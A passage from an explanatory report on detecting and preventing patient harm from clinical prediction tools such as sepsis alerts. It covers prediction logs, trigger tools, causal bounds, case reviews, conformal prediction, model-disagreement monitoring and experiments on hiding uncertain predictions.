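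For this reason, the clinician's own plan is the most valuable item in the table and the hardest to get. Software can prompt a doctor to enter a plan before it displays a recommended dose. But a sepsis alert often reaches people who weren't thinking about that patient, so there is no plan to record. In an emergency, entering a plan would also delay treatment. A hospital could instead use the orders and notes that staff wrote before the alert, and ask for plans only in a sample of less urgent cases.

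*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard format for such records, called MedLog. Each time a model runs, the software creates a record with nine fields for the technical details of the run, the model version, the user, the patient, the inputs, the model's intermediate results, its output, the outcome and any feedback. The software writes the first part before the model has finished, so a record exists even if the model crashes. Staff or software can add outcomes days later and note how strongly they are linked to the prediction. The format has no field for what the clinician planned before the prediction, so it can show that a treatment followed a prediction but is less useful for showing that the prediction was the reason.

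The researchers tried MedLog at four sites, including an intensive care unit in Bern, Switzerland. Over 114 days, they collected 223,840 records on 212 patients from BEACON, a model that warns of failing circulation or breathing. The records revealed a fault that doctors could not see at the bedside. Among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last lactate test was less than two hours old, but only 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. Doctors tend to order the test when they are worried, so the model had apparently learned to link a long gap between tests with low risk. A doctor who saw the score fall might have thought the patient was improving. If such a patient were harmed, reviewers could find the fault because the log contains the age of each measurement.

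The Bern records also show how hard it is to infer cause from timing. Patients had a lactate test within four hours of 74% of alarms, compared with 60% of randomly chosen periods without an alarm. The alarms may have prompted the extra tests, or doctors may have already noticed the patients getting worse and would have ordered the tests anyway. Noori and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate the two explanations.

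*Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2025) proposes a different format, which records whether an expert overrode the AI's advice and what the expert chose instead. An override shows that the expert disagreed. But wrong advice can injure someone when the expert follows it, and in those cases the record doesn't show whether the expert would have done the same without the advice. The paper is conceptual, and the link between its measurements and patients' outcomes is untested.

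Detailed logs take up a lot of storage. Noori and colleagues suggest that hospitals could keep full details only for a sample of predictions, or only for risky ones. Keeping details only for high scores would be a mistake, because reviewers would then have little information for investigating cases where a low score delayed treatment.

### Searching charts for injuries

A log helps only if somebody suspects an injury and checks the log. *Trigger Tool–Based Automated Adverse Event Detection in Electronic Health Records* (Musy, Ausserhofer and colleagues, 2018) cites evaluations in which voluntary staff reports identified only 2% to 8% of harmful events. Hospitals therefore also search their records for triggers, which are patterns that mark a chart for review.

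The best-known method is the Global Trigger Tool, which the Institute for Healthcare Improvement developed in 2003. A nurse looks through the chart for triggers, such as an abnormal laboratory value or a blood transfusion. If the nurse finds any, a doctor reads the chart and decides whether the patient's care caused an injury. *Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients* (Gutiérrez-Mendoza, Manias and Nicholson, 2025) reviewed 100 studies of trigger tools. About ten reported the accuracy of the Global Trigger Tool. On average, it found 86.6% of the patients with an adverse event, and 54.5% of the patients it flagged had one.

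These figures depend on the judgement of reviewers, who often disagree. Researchers measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 if two people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. According to *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool*, an earlier review found an average kappa of 0.65 for the Global Trigger Tool. *The Harvard medical practice study trigger system performance in deceased patients* tested an older set of triggers by screening charts twice and found an average kappa of 0.42 for individual triggers.

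A computer can do the first stage. Musy and colleagues found 11 studies of partly or fully automated triggers, with a median positive predictive value of 40%, but the results varied widely. For example, naloxone reverses an opioid overdose, so an order for it may mean that a patient received too much morphine. Between 20% and 91% of naloxone triggers turned out to be real adverse events, depending on which of five studies reported them. A hospital would therefore have to check a trigger on its own charts before relying on it.

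Many injuries appear only in written notes. Wu, Eastwood and colleagues (2022), in *Developing EMR-based algorithms to Identify hospital adverse events*, describe a way to search these notes. Experts supply a few keywords, such as "bedsore" and "pressure ulcer", and the software first uses them to pick out notes that probably describe the injury. It then learns from the surrounding words that an abbreviation such as "decub" means the same thing, and repeats the process until the results stop improving.

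*Improving Detection of Hospital Adverse Events Using Machine Learning* (Cheligeer, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a later test of the same project's software on 9,566 patients at four hospitals in Calgary, Canada. For 17 types of adverse event, the software detected 75% to 100% of cases, while diagnosis codes detected 0% to 37%. But only 1% to 34% of the cases the software flagged were real.

### Triggers designed for predictions

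All of these methods look for injuries from any cause. To find injuries that a prediction may have caused, a hospital could combine the prediction log with the treatment record and search for a separate pattern for each of the three routes to harm described earlier.

| Route to harm | Pattern to search for | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A false alert leads to the wrong treatment | A doctor orders fluid soon after an alert, then stops it early or gives a drug to remove fluid | The doctor ruled out sepsis before the fluid did any damage |
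| A low score delays the right treatment | After hours of low scores, the patient needs a rapid response team or emergency transfer to intensive care | The patient deteriorated suddenly, without earlier signs |
| False alerts take staff away | Several alerts reach one ward within an hour, while another patient's checks are overdue and that patient then needs emergency care | The ward was short-staffed |

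A pattern like the first is already used to find orders that staff entered for the wrong patient. *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry* (Garrod, Fox and Rutter, 2023) reviews methods for finding these errors. The most widely used method searches for an order that someone withdraws within 10 minutes and re-enters for a different patient within the next 10. About 76% of the cases it finds are real errors. The paper also describes a study in which reviewers judged 66% of the drug orders that doctors had stopped within 45 minutes to be inappropriate. A quick reversal is therefore a fairly good sign of a mistake, although someone may have caught the mistake before it did any harm.

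Another approach is to search for treatment that is unusual for the patient's condition. *Conditional Outlier Detection for Clinical Alerting* (Hauskrecht, Valko and colleagues, 2010) describes an early experiment with records from around 2005 on 4,486 heart surgery patients. The software estimated how likely doctors were to order each test or drug given the patient's condition, and flagged decisions that differed from usual practice. Specialists considered 121 of 222 flagged decisions worth an alert. The researchers had picked those 222 from the strongest signals, so the share would probably be lower in routine use. The method would also miss an injury if most doctors followed the same bad advice, because the harmful treatment would then be usual.

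The patterns in the table are proposals. A hospital that adopted them would have to measure how many injuries they detect and how many of the flagged cases are false alarms.

### Why most flagged cases will be false

Injuries caused by predictions are probably rare, so even an accurate trigger would produce mostly false flags. Suppose that 2 in every 1,000 alerts injure a patient, and that a trigger flags 90% of the harmful alerts (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 95% of the harmless ones (its specificity). In 10,000 alerts, we would expect the following.

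| | Alert caused an injury | Alert caused no injury | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 499 | 517 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 9,481 | 9,483 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

Only 18 of the 517 flagged cases, or about 3.5%, are real injuries. If a reviewer needs 20 minutes per chart, reviewing all 517 will take about 172 hours.

If a trigger for prediction-caused injuries had the same average sensitivity and specificity as the Global Trigger Tool, only about one in 184 flagged cases would be an injury caused by a prediction. The Global Trigger Tool's flags are correct much more often because it covers adverse events of every kind, which occur in about a third of hospital admissions according to the review cited in the Estonian study.

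A second trigger can reduce the number of cases to review. If the hospital ran one with the same accuracy on the 517 flagged cases, and its errors were unrelated to those of the first, about 41 cases would remain, including 16 real injuries. But the hospital would miss four of the 20 injuries instead of two. In practice, the reduction in cases would be smaller, because two triggers that search the same chart tend to make the same mistakes.

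The injuries a trigger misses are also hard to count. In this example, there are two among 9,483 unflagged cases, so a random sample of 500 would probably contain neither. A hospital that reviewed such a sample could wrongly conclude that the trigger catches every injury.

### How likely is it that the alert caused this death?

Once reviewers have found a suspicious death, they need to estimate the chance that the patient would have lived without the alert, which statisticians call the probability of necessity. In the notation used earlier, it is the chance that Y₀ = 1 (survival without the alert) among patients for whom Y₁ = 0 (death with the alert).

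A randomized trial can't give this number exactly, but it sets limits on it:

lowest value = max(0, (p₁ − p₀) / p₁)

highest value = min(1, (1 − p₀) / p₁)

Here p₁ is the death rate with alerts and p₀ is the death rate without them. Suppose the trial finds that p₁ is 12% and p₀ is 9%. Among 1,000 flagged patients, 120 would die with alerts and 90 without. Many combinations of individual outcomes fit these totals, and the table shows the two extremes.

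| Patients who would | If alerts cause as few deaths as possible | If alerts cause as many deaths as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Die either way | 90 | 0 |
| Die only with the alert | 30 | 120 |
| Die only without the alert | 0 | 90 |
| Survive either way | 880 | 790 |
| Share of deaths in the alert group that alerts caused | 25% | 100% |

At least a quarter of the deaths in the alert group happened because of the alerts, but the trial can't show which ones. The share would be exactly a quarter if the alerts saved no one, but hospitals use alerts because they expect them to save some patients. The alerts led to 30 more deaths overall, so if they saved 10 patients, they must have caused 40 deaths.

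The highest value falls below 100% only when most patients die. If 80% of patients die with alerts and 60% die without them, only 40% would have survived without alerts, so the alerts caused at most half of the deaths in the alert group.

In the kidney-alert trial, 15.6% of patients at the two non-teaching hospitals died with alerts and 8.6% without. If that difference was real, the formula implies that alerts caused at least 45% of the deaths in the alert group there. Across all six hospitals, death rates were the same with and without alerts, so the share could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, and we can't tell from the trial whether an alert caused any particular death. The formula also doesn't account for chance, so when a trial has few deaths, the limits it gives are as uncertain as the death rates.

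Results for similar patients can narrow the range. In the earlier example, a sepsis alert raised the death rate from 10% to 20% among patients with heart failure and left it at 10% for everyone else. For a patient with heart failure who died after an alert, the chance that the alert caused the death is at least 50%. The overall death rates alone, 11% with the alert and 10% without it, would give a lower limit of 9%.

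The chart may contain more specific evidence, such as a fluid order placed before the alert. Judging how much this evidence changes the probability takes clinical knowledge that no formula can replace.

These limits don't help in the case of the man whose sepsis score stayed at 12 while his nurse waited. A trial that hides alerts from a random group measures the effect of alerts only on patients whose scores would trigger one. His score would not have triggered an alert in either group, so the trial can't show what a correct alert would have done for him.

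### Reviewing a case step by step

Surgeons have long held morbidity and mortality conferences to learn from deaths and complications. In *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026) propose a similar review for injuries and near misses that involve AI. Staff who notice a problem record what the tool produced, what a safe output would have been, what they did and what happened to the patient. Investigators then add technical details, such as the model version and the logs, if they can get them. A panel that includes clinicians and safety specialists classifies the case, chooses a remedy and makes someone responsible for it. The review does not assign blame to individuals.

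The classification has four parts. The trigger is the condition that exposed a weakness (above, the word meant a search pattern). The mechanism is how the tool, or the way staff used it, created a risk. The clinical pathway is the effect on the patient's care, and the corrective action is the remedy. The table applies these parts to one of the researchers' own cases and to the woman with heart failure. The researchers' case concerns methotrexate, an arthritis drug that is dangerous if a patient takes it daily instead of weekly.

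| | Methotrexate refill | Sepsis alert in heart failure |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Old records gave no schedule, and the label on the patient's bottle said "daily" | Heart failure caused breathlessness and a racing heart, which are also signs of sepsis |
| Mechanism | The AI accepted the instruction on the bottle | The score crossed the threshold, and the protocol called for fluid after every alert |
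| Clinical pathway | A doctor who followed the advice could have poisoned the patient | The doctor gave more fluid than her heart could pump |
| Corrective action | An automatic check of the dosing schedule and a pharmacist's review | A check for heart failure before staff give fluid |

Separating the model's contribution to the injury from the protocol's helps the panel choose a remedy. Retraining the sepsis model might reduce false alerts, but changing the protocol would protect patients with heart failure even when an alert is false.

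The evidence for the framework is thin. Mui and colleagues tested it on five illustrative cases from outpatient care, which they generated by prompting language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Two of the researchers classified the cases and agreed on all 20 classifications, but they had helped to develop the scheme and the mistakes were clear, which made agreement more likely. None of the cases involved a real injury or emergency care, where reviewers would have to separate the effect of a prediction from that of a severe illness. The researchers say the framework still needs testing in practice.

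These reviews are also likely to miss some injuries. Mui and colleagues point out that staff are more likely to report a case if they realize AI was involved. A nurse who gave fluid after an alert may remember the alert, but nobody is likely to report an alert that never appeared. The reporting form also has a field for the safe output but none for what the clinician would have done without the tool, so the panel compares the case with a correct prediction and may not consider what would have happened with no tool.

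### Can AI judge which decisions were dangerous?

Reading charts by hand is slow, so researchers have tested whether a language model can do part of the work. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, used 300 cases: 96 heart patients from a Chinese hospital, 96 from a US hospital database and 108 published teaching cases. They replayed each case in stages, giving several AI systems only the information available at that point. The systems proposed tests and treatments, and finally a diagnosis. A separate language model then rated the potential harm of each proposal from none to severe.

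To check the judge, three people with clinical backgrounds independently rated every decision in a sample of 300 replays, and senior physicians settled the largest disagreements. By this standard, among replays that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, 55.2% of those from the Chinese hospital included at least one decision with moderate or severe potential for harm, compared with 76.2% for the US patients and 39.6% for the teaching cases. In the Chinese hospital's replays, the most common failure was leaving out an urgent action. A review that checked only whether the AI's diagnosis was right would miss these decisions.

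The automated judge agreed only weakly with the physicians. It rated 50.0% of decisions as potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% under the physicians' standard, and the kappa between them was 0.21. These figures imply that about a third of the judge's warnings were correct by the physicians' standard, and that the judge missed more than a quarter of the decisions that were potentially unsafe by that standard. A hospital could perhaps use such a judge to choose charts for review, but not to determine what happened.

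The human ratings used as the standard are also uncertain. In a separate pilot, all ten raters reviewed the same 50 errors, and they agreed on whether an error could cause moderate or severe harm only slightly more than chance would predict (kappa 0.16). People who know how a case ended also tend to judge earlier decisions too harshly. The researchers tried to limit this by telling the judge to consider only what was known at the time and to accept any reasonable alternative.

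The study also tested what happens after someone corrects an AI system's mistake. The system fixed 73.6% of errors when told what was wrong and why, and 24.8% when told only to reconsider. But it made a new, unrelated unsafe proposal within two stages in 30.2% of cases after a full correction, compared with 19.7% after being told only to reconsider. Reviewers who stop at the first mistake may therefore miss the one that injured the patient.

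No doctor acted on any of these proposals, so the ratings can identify dangerous advice but can't establish that it injured anyone. The replay also can't show what would have happened if staff had followed the AI's advice. For example, if the AI requested a test that the patient never had, no result was available.

### Automatic detection in live care

No system appears to have been shown to automatically identify injuries caused by predictions in a working emergency department or intensive care unit. The Bern project came closest, because it logged a live model and linked its predictions to later events. But researchers, not software, discovered the problem with old lactate results. They found a fault in the scores but did not show that it had injured a patient.

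A hospital with a holdout could test an automatic trigger without deciding the cause of any single injury. It would run the same search on patients whose alerts staff saw and on patients whose alerts the software hid. For hidden alerts, the search would start when the alert would have appeared. Reviewers who didn't know which group a patient was in would confirm the injuries. Suppose they confirmed fluid injuries in 3% of the patients with visible alerts and 2% of the others. By the same formula as for deaths, the alerts would have caused at least a third of the injuries in the first group. A hospital that flags 10 patients a day and hides half of the alerts would need about two years to detect a difference of that size.

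## What can a tool check before it shows a prediction?

The methods described so far find harm after it has happened. Software can also check a prediction before anyone sees it, and hide it or add a warning if something looks wrong. The first checks cover the patient's data and whether the patient resembles those the model learned from. Later checks cover how uncertain the prediction is, whether other models agree with it, and whether the score is steady. A prediction that passes all of these checks can still be wrong.

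### Missing, old and impossible data

The simplest check applies fixed rules to each input. A body temperature of 370°C is probably a typing error for 37.0°C, and a heart rate of zero in a patient with normal blood pressure probably means a sensor has come off. The software can reject both values.

Missing data are harder to deal with, because many models fill a gap with a typical value. In *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*, Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) report that COMPOSER, the sepsis tool from San Diego, uses the average lactate value when a patient has no result yet. A patient who has had few tests can therefore look healthier than he is, and the researchers warn that his low score may give staff false confidence. They started predictions only two hours into an emergency department visit and four hours into an intensive care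 stay, partly so that enough data could build up.

COMPOSER keeps using an old result until a new one arrives, but gives it less weight as it ages. It converts each result to a distance from the average and multiplies that distance by

weight = 2 × (1 − 1 / (1 + exp(−α² × hours / 24)))

Here "hours" is the age of the result, and the model learns a separate value of α for each measurement. A new result has a weight of 1. If α is 1, the weight falls to 0.54 after a day and 0.24 after two days.

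This weighting moves old results towards the average. If a patient's lactate was dangerously high yesterday and nobody has repeated the test, the model with α at 1 treats the result as about half as abnormal as it was, although the patient may have got worse since.

Checks on inputs also miss wrong values that look plausible. If a nurse puts the wrong name on a blood sample, a patient with sepsis may get somebody else's normal lactate result. The result is recent and within the possible range, so the software accepts it and calculates a low score.

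### Patients unlike the training data

COMPOSER next checks whether the patient resembles past patients. It uses conformal prediction, a family of methods that rank a new case against past cases by how unusual it is.

The software stores two sets of examples from the training data, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it. Every hour, it measures how similar the new patient's data are to each set. It then calculates the share of examples in each set that are at least as unusual as the new patient. If the share is 5% or less for both sets, the software labels the case "indeterminate" and gives no sepsis score.

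Suppose the sepsis set and the non-sepsis set each contain 1,000 examples. If 30 of the sepsis examples and 20 of the non-sepsis examples are at least as unusual as the new patient, the shares are 3% and 2%, and the case is indeterminate. If 80 of the sepsis examples are at least that unusual instead, the sepsis share is 8%, and the patient gets a score.

Shashikumar and colleagues tested COMPOSER on more than 6 million hourly predictions. It labelled about 20% of the hours without sepsis and 8% of those with sepsis as indeterminate. At a hospital whose data was not used to train the model, it gave 78% fewer false alarms than an ordinary neural network in the emergency department and 86% fewer in intensive care. The rejection step may explain only part of the difference, because COMPOSER also gives less weight to old results.

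This check measures how closely a patient resembles past patients, but even a close match can get the wrong prediction. The woman with heart failure in the earlier example has symptoms that match the stored sepsis cases, so the software gives her a high score.

Mistakes on familiar-looking patients also seem to explain most of the sepsis that COMPOSER missed. Depending on the hospital and unit, between 4% and 9.5% of patients with sepsis never triggered an alert in the period when one would have counted as correct. But COMPOSER typically labelled every hour in that period indeterminate for only about 1% of patients with sepsis, so most of the missed patients must have received at least one score, but none high enough to trigger an alert.

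### How conformal prediction measures uncertainty

A patient can resemble past patients and still be a borderline case. Another form of conformal prediction deals with this by listing the outcomes the model can't rule out. The hospital chooses how often the list may leave out the true outcome.

Suppose a hospital accepts a 10% error rate. It selects 99 past patients, called calibration cases, whose outcomes it knows and whose records were not used to train the model. For each one, the software calculates a nonconformity score, which here is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. For a patient who had sepsis, a predicted risk of 80% gives a score of 0.20, and a predicted risk of 30% gives a score of 0.70.

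The software sorts the 99 scores from smallest to largest and picks one as the cut-off. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) gives the rule for its position, rounded up to a whole number if necessary:

(1 − 0.10) × (99 + 1) = 90

The cut-off is therefore the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.65, the software lists every outcome that would score 0.65 or less for a new patient.

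| Predicted risk of sepsis | Score if the patient has sepsis | Score if not | Outcomes on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.80 | Sepsis |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | Sepsis, no sepsis |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.10 | No sepsis |

When both outcomes are on the list, the tool can hide the prediction or mark it as uncertain.

The method works because the new patient's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with the 99 old scores. It is at or below the cut-off in 90 of those places, so the list has a 90% probability of containing the true outcome. If no two scores are equal, the probability is at most 91%, according to the formula in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025). This reasoning assumes that the patients are exchangeable, meaning that the new patient could have appeared anywhere among the old ones without changing the probabilities.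 The assumption fails if the hospital starts to admit sicker patients.

### An average, not a promise for one patient

The 90% is an average over patients, and *Conformalized Deep Splines for Optimal and Efficient Prediction Sets* (2023) states that the method guarantees nothing for an individual. Suppose 5 of 100 patients have sepsis. The tool could meet the hospital's 90% target if its list contained the true outcome for 90 of the 95 patients without sepsis and for none of the five with it.

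The hospital can avoid this by calculating a separate cut-off from past patients with sepsis. By the rule above, it would need at least nine such patients, but a sample of 99 unselected patients would include only about five.

The 90% is also an average over all the sets of calibration cases the hospital might have drawn. By the formula in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the true figure varies between sets of 99 cases with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so one hospital might have 87% and another 93%. With 999 cases, the standard deviation is about 1 point.

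*Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) warns that the lists can meet their target overall but fall short for patients with no recorded urine output. The researchers calculated separate cut-offs for patients with and without a measurement. In intensive care data, this improved results for the groups they had selected, but the improvement did not carry over evenly to other groups or to individual hospitals.

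The guarantee can fail badly when the patients change. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested models of chronic kidney disease on patients from a different database. The list of outcomes was meant to include the true one for 90% of patients, but that share fell from as high as 97% to between 22% and 25%. Two of the models still listed a single outcome for almost every patient, so they looked certain but were wrong about three-quarters of the time. The paper recommends treating such a drop as a sign that the model no longer suits its patients. But a hospital can calculate the drop only once it knows the true outcomes, which is too late for the first patients.

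A change in how common the disease is can alone break the guarantee, as *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) showed by resampling its test data. If the hospital knows in advance what mix of diseases to expect, the paper recommends adjusting the calibration cases to match.

### Confident mistakes

A simpler check uses the model's confidence score. *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* evaluated software that detects bleeding in brain scans. When the researchers set aside 73 scans with a confidence below 60% for a radiologist to review, the AUC rose from 0.797 to 0.865. But the number of missed bleeds fell only from 19 to 16, because the other 16 had confidence scores above 60%.

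*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a second check that COMPOSER's developers added for uncertain scores. A language model reviews cases with scores in a range where few alerts turn out to be correct. It considers 19 conditions, including sepsis and several that resemble it, such as heart failure. This could help the woman with heart failure if her sepsis score were in the uncertain range, but the tool would skip the second check if her score were very high.

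### Disagreement among models

Hospitals usually can't inspect how commercial software works, so they may not be able to calculate how uncertain its predictions are. Researchers at Stanford University propose training several other models for the same task and comparing their predictions with the commercial model's. In the preprint *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) tested this by training five models of different designs on 18,370 public brain scans, then running them alongside a commercial bleed detector on 2,919 scans from their own institution.

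| | Commercial model right | Commercial model wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 | 9% |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 | 35% |

The commercial model was wrong about four times as often when at least one of the others disagreed, so disagreement was a useful warning. But in 138 cases, all five models made the same mistake as the commercial one. The study's totals imply that 117 of these were missed bleeds. In those cases, a radiologist who relied on the agreement would have felt more confident that the patient had no bleed.

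The five models' mistakes overlapped much more than independent mistakes would. If each model had been wrong on one scan in five, independently of the others and of the commercial model, all five would have shared about one in 3,000 of the commercial model's mistakes. They shared nearly one in four. The five were all trained on the same public scans, and they tended to fail on the same very small bleeds and on features that look like bleeding, such as calcium deposits.

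The proposed display shows the radiologist whether to have increased, similar or decreased confidence in the commercial model's answer. If that model finds no bleed, the display shows "decreased confidence" only when all five other models find one. If four of the five find a bleed, the radiologist still sees "similar confidence".

The researchers set this strict threshold to limit false alarms, which are a particular problem when bleeds are rare. They considered the warnings worthwhile whenever the commercial model reported a bleed. When it reported no bleed, they found a clear net benefit only if 30% of patients had one. In Stanford's emergency department, 6.5% of patients did.

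This comparison may undervalue the warnings. If 5% of patients have a bleed, the published percentages imply about four corrected misses and 14 unnecessary second looks for every 1,000 scans on which the commercial model found nothing. Many radiologists would probably accept that trade-off. But this assumes that radiologists correct every flagged mistake, and the researchers did not test the display with radiologists.

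The policy brief *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) recommends that policymakers consider requiring vendors to make this kind of monitoring possible. It also suggests that the American College of Radiology include such monitoring when accrediting hospitals' use of AI. The brief reports that the method's performance varied by gender, age and race, so a hospital would need to test it on its own patients first.

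### Stability over successive readings

If a patient's score jumps from 20 to 60 and back within ten minutes and no new results have arrived, something is probably wrong with the data or the model.

Keoliya, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Prediction of Adverse Events in Medical Time-Series Data*, propose a way to measure how stable a risk score is over time. They take pairs of scores no more than ten minutes apart, divide each change in risk by the time between the scores, and average the results. They also count how often the score crosses the alert threshold in either direction.

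A steady score can be inaccurate. In a test on dangerously high potassium, one model's scores barely changed, but its positive predictive value, averaged over all thresholds, was only about 15%. Less steady models did about as well. The score that stayed at 12 while the man with early sepsis got worse would also pass a stability check.

A sudden jump in a score can also be correct. If a patient's score rises from 20 to 60 just after a high lactate result, staff need to see it immediately. Suppressing every jump would delay that warning, so a tool should first check whether new data explain the change.

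### What clinicians do when a prediction is hidden

The woman with heart failure could pass all five checks. Her data are complete and recent, and she resembles past patients with sepsis. Her score is far above the threshold and rises steadily, and other models trained on similar records would probably make the same mistake. If she passes every check, the tool will show staff the wrong prediction, however it handles uncertain cases.

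Selective prediction means hiding the predictions that fail a check. Simulations of it usually assume that clinicians who don't see a prediction decide as they would without any tool. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states.

The study's 45 cases came from the records of real patients with acute respiratory failure. Pneumonia, heart failure and COPD (a chronic lung disease) can cause it, alone or together. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's record to determine the causes. For each case, the clinicians in the study estimated how likely each cause was and chose treatments. The correct choices were antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics (drugs that remove fluid) for heart failure and steroids for COPD.

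Each clinician worked through nine cases, the first three without AI and the other six with a model's scores for the three possible causes. In three of those six, the researchers had identified at least one score as likely to mislead. They randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of any score identified as likely to mislead, and still saw the rest. Before continuing, they had to confirm that the message did not indicate whether the patient had the condition.

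The table covers treatment decisions for the conditions with misleading scores.

| | Correct treatment decisions | Patients who needed a treatment but did not get it | Patients who got a treatment they did not need |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Wrong predictions hidden | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Wrong predictions made the clinicians' decisions worse, and hiding them recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. The remaining gap between 55% and 62% could be due to chance.

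Hiding the wrong predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to about the level without AI, but it barely changed undertreatment. Clinicians still failed to treat 42% of the patients who needed treatment, compared with 31% without AI. The rate was almost the same as the 42% when they saw the wrong predictions.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest two explanations. Clinicians may have taken the message as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had confirmed that it did not mean this. They may also have given more weight to the conditions whose scores they could still see, because those came to mind more easily.

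### How much weight the experiment can bear

The result was more encouraging for diagnostic accuracy, which the researchers had chosen in advance as the main outcome. Clinicians diagnosed 63% of these conditions correctly without AI, 53% when they saw the wrong predictions and 62% when the tool hid them. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% without AI to 46% with hidden predictions, but the difference was not statistically significant. The finding on undertreatment therefore needs to be replicated.

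The AI also helped with conditions where its predictions were mostly right, raising the share of correct treatment decisions from 76% without AI to 81% when clinicians saw every score and 83% in the group with hidden predictions. The model was mostly right on 107 of its 135 predictions. If we weight the results accordingly, clinicians made about 73% of all treatment decisions correctly without AI, 75% with every prediction visible and 77% with the wrong ones hidden.

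That last figure overstates how well a real system would do, because the researchers chose which predictions to hide using the patients' known diagnoses, which a tool on a ward would not have. They hid every wrong prediction, and only about 11% of the hidden predictions were correct. If the Stanford system hid the commercial model's answer whenever at least one of the five other models disagreed, 65% of the hidden answers would be correct, and radiologists would still see nearly a quarter of the commercial model's wrong answers.

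Hiding predictions may do less harm when clinicians have experience with such tools. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used one in their practice, the share of needed treatments they missed was 13 percentage points higher with hidden predictions than without AI. Among the 78 who had, it was 2 points higher. The researchers did not test this difference statistically, and the experienced group was older and included more physicians, so the result doesn't prove that training would solve the problem.

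The clinicians also always saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness or practice could have affected the comparison with those cases. The comparison between the two AI groups does not have this weakness because it was randomized. The clinicians were answering an online survey, where a wrong answer could not harm a patient.

### What "the model defers to you" should mean

This message should mean only that the tool offers no estimate for the condition, and that the clinician should assess the patient for it as if there were no tool. The patient may well have the condition.

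The message does not mean that the risk is low or that the scores still on the screen are correct. A tool that hides its heart failure score because the data are unclear may still show a confident but wrong score for pneumonia.

More specific wording might help. A display could read "No estimate for heart failure: chest X-ray missing. Heart failure is still possible." Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious what staff should do with COMPOSER's indeterminate cases. They similarly suggest separating the cases with missing data from the rest, so that the tool can recommend a further test. These are proposals, and the experiment gives some reason for caution, since clinicians undertreated patients even after confirming what the message meant.

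Hidden predictions are even easier to misread when a tool only sends alerts, because a nurse who receives no message can't tell whether the patient's sepsis score was low or the tool had no usable score. Instead of sending an alert, the hospital could put a mark on the ward's patient list beside each patient without a usable score. At the rates in the COMPOSER study, nearly one patient in five would have this mark at any time, so staff might soon stop noticing it.

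## What should a tool do when the information conflicts?

A prediction that passes every automatic check can still conflict with other information about the patient. It may differ from a doctor's judgement, or the patient may get worse despite a low score. The patient's data may also be inconsistent. These conflicts have different causes, so they need different responses.

| What disagrees | Example | Possible explanations | What the software can do |
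|---|---|---|---|
| Two pieces of patient data | A finger sensor shows an oxygen level of 84%, and a blood sample shows 96% | The sensor has slipped, or the level changed between the two measurements | Compare the times and calculate the score with each value |
| The prediction and the clinician's judgement | The sepsis score is high, but the doctor thinks the patient has heart failure | The doctor has seen something that isn't in the record, or has missed something that is | Show which data the score used |
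| The prediction and what happens next | The score is high, but the patient never develops sepsis | The prediction was wrong, treatment worked, or the patient was lucky | Update the score and store the outcome for comparison with other patients |

### When two measurements disagree

The tool can calculate the score with each value to show whether the disagreement affects the alert. Suppose the alert threshold is 25. If a patient's score is 41 with the sensor's oxygen level and 33 with the laboratory's, staff should examine him either way and needn't wait for a new measurement. If the scores are 41 and 12, only the sensor's value triggers the alert, and the display should prompt the nurse to check the sensor. The tool should not average the two oxygen levels, because the result, 90%, may be a level the patient never had. Calculating the score twice is a proposal, but it would be easy to test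 in silent mode.

Sometimes a tool can help just by pointing out a contradiction. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, asked 25 physicians to think aloud as they decided how to treat sepsis patients described in writing. One patient had a history of heart valve disease, which is a reason to be careful with fluid, but her latest heart scan showed no valve disease. One version of the display listed the valve disease as an unusual feature of her case. Four of the five physicians who saw it looked for more evidence about her heart and concluded that she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six physicians without AI gave her more than a litre.

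These numbers are very small, and the study did not establish that more fluid was right for this patient. Still, the display changed how physicians reasoned, even though it made no recommendation. A list of features typical of the case had no visible effect. Some physicians also said they would want to form their own impression before seeing such a display.

### Combining an alert with a laboratory result

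Suppose a doctor sees a sepsis alert for a patient whose lactate is normal. The alert makes sepsis more likely, and the normal lactate makes it less likely. The doctor can combine the two findings using likelihood ratios. A finding's likelihood ratio is the share of patients with the disease who have the finding, divided by the share of patients without the disease who have it.

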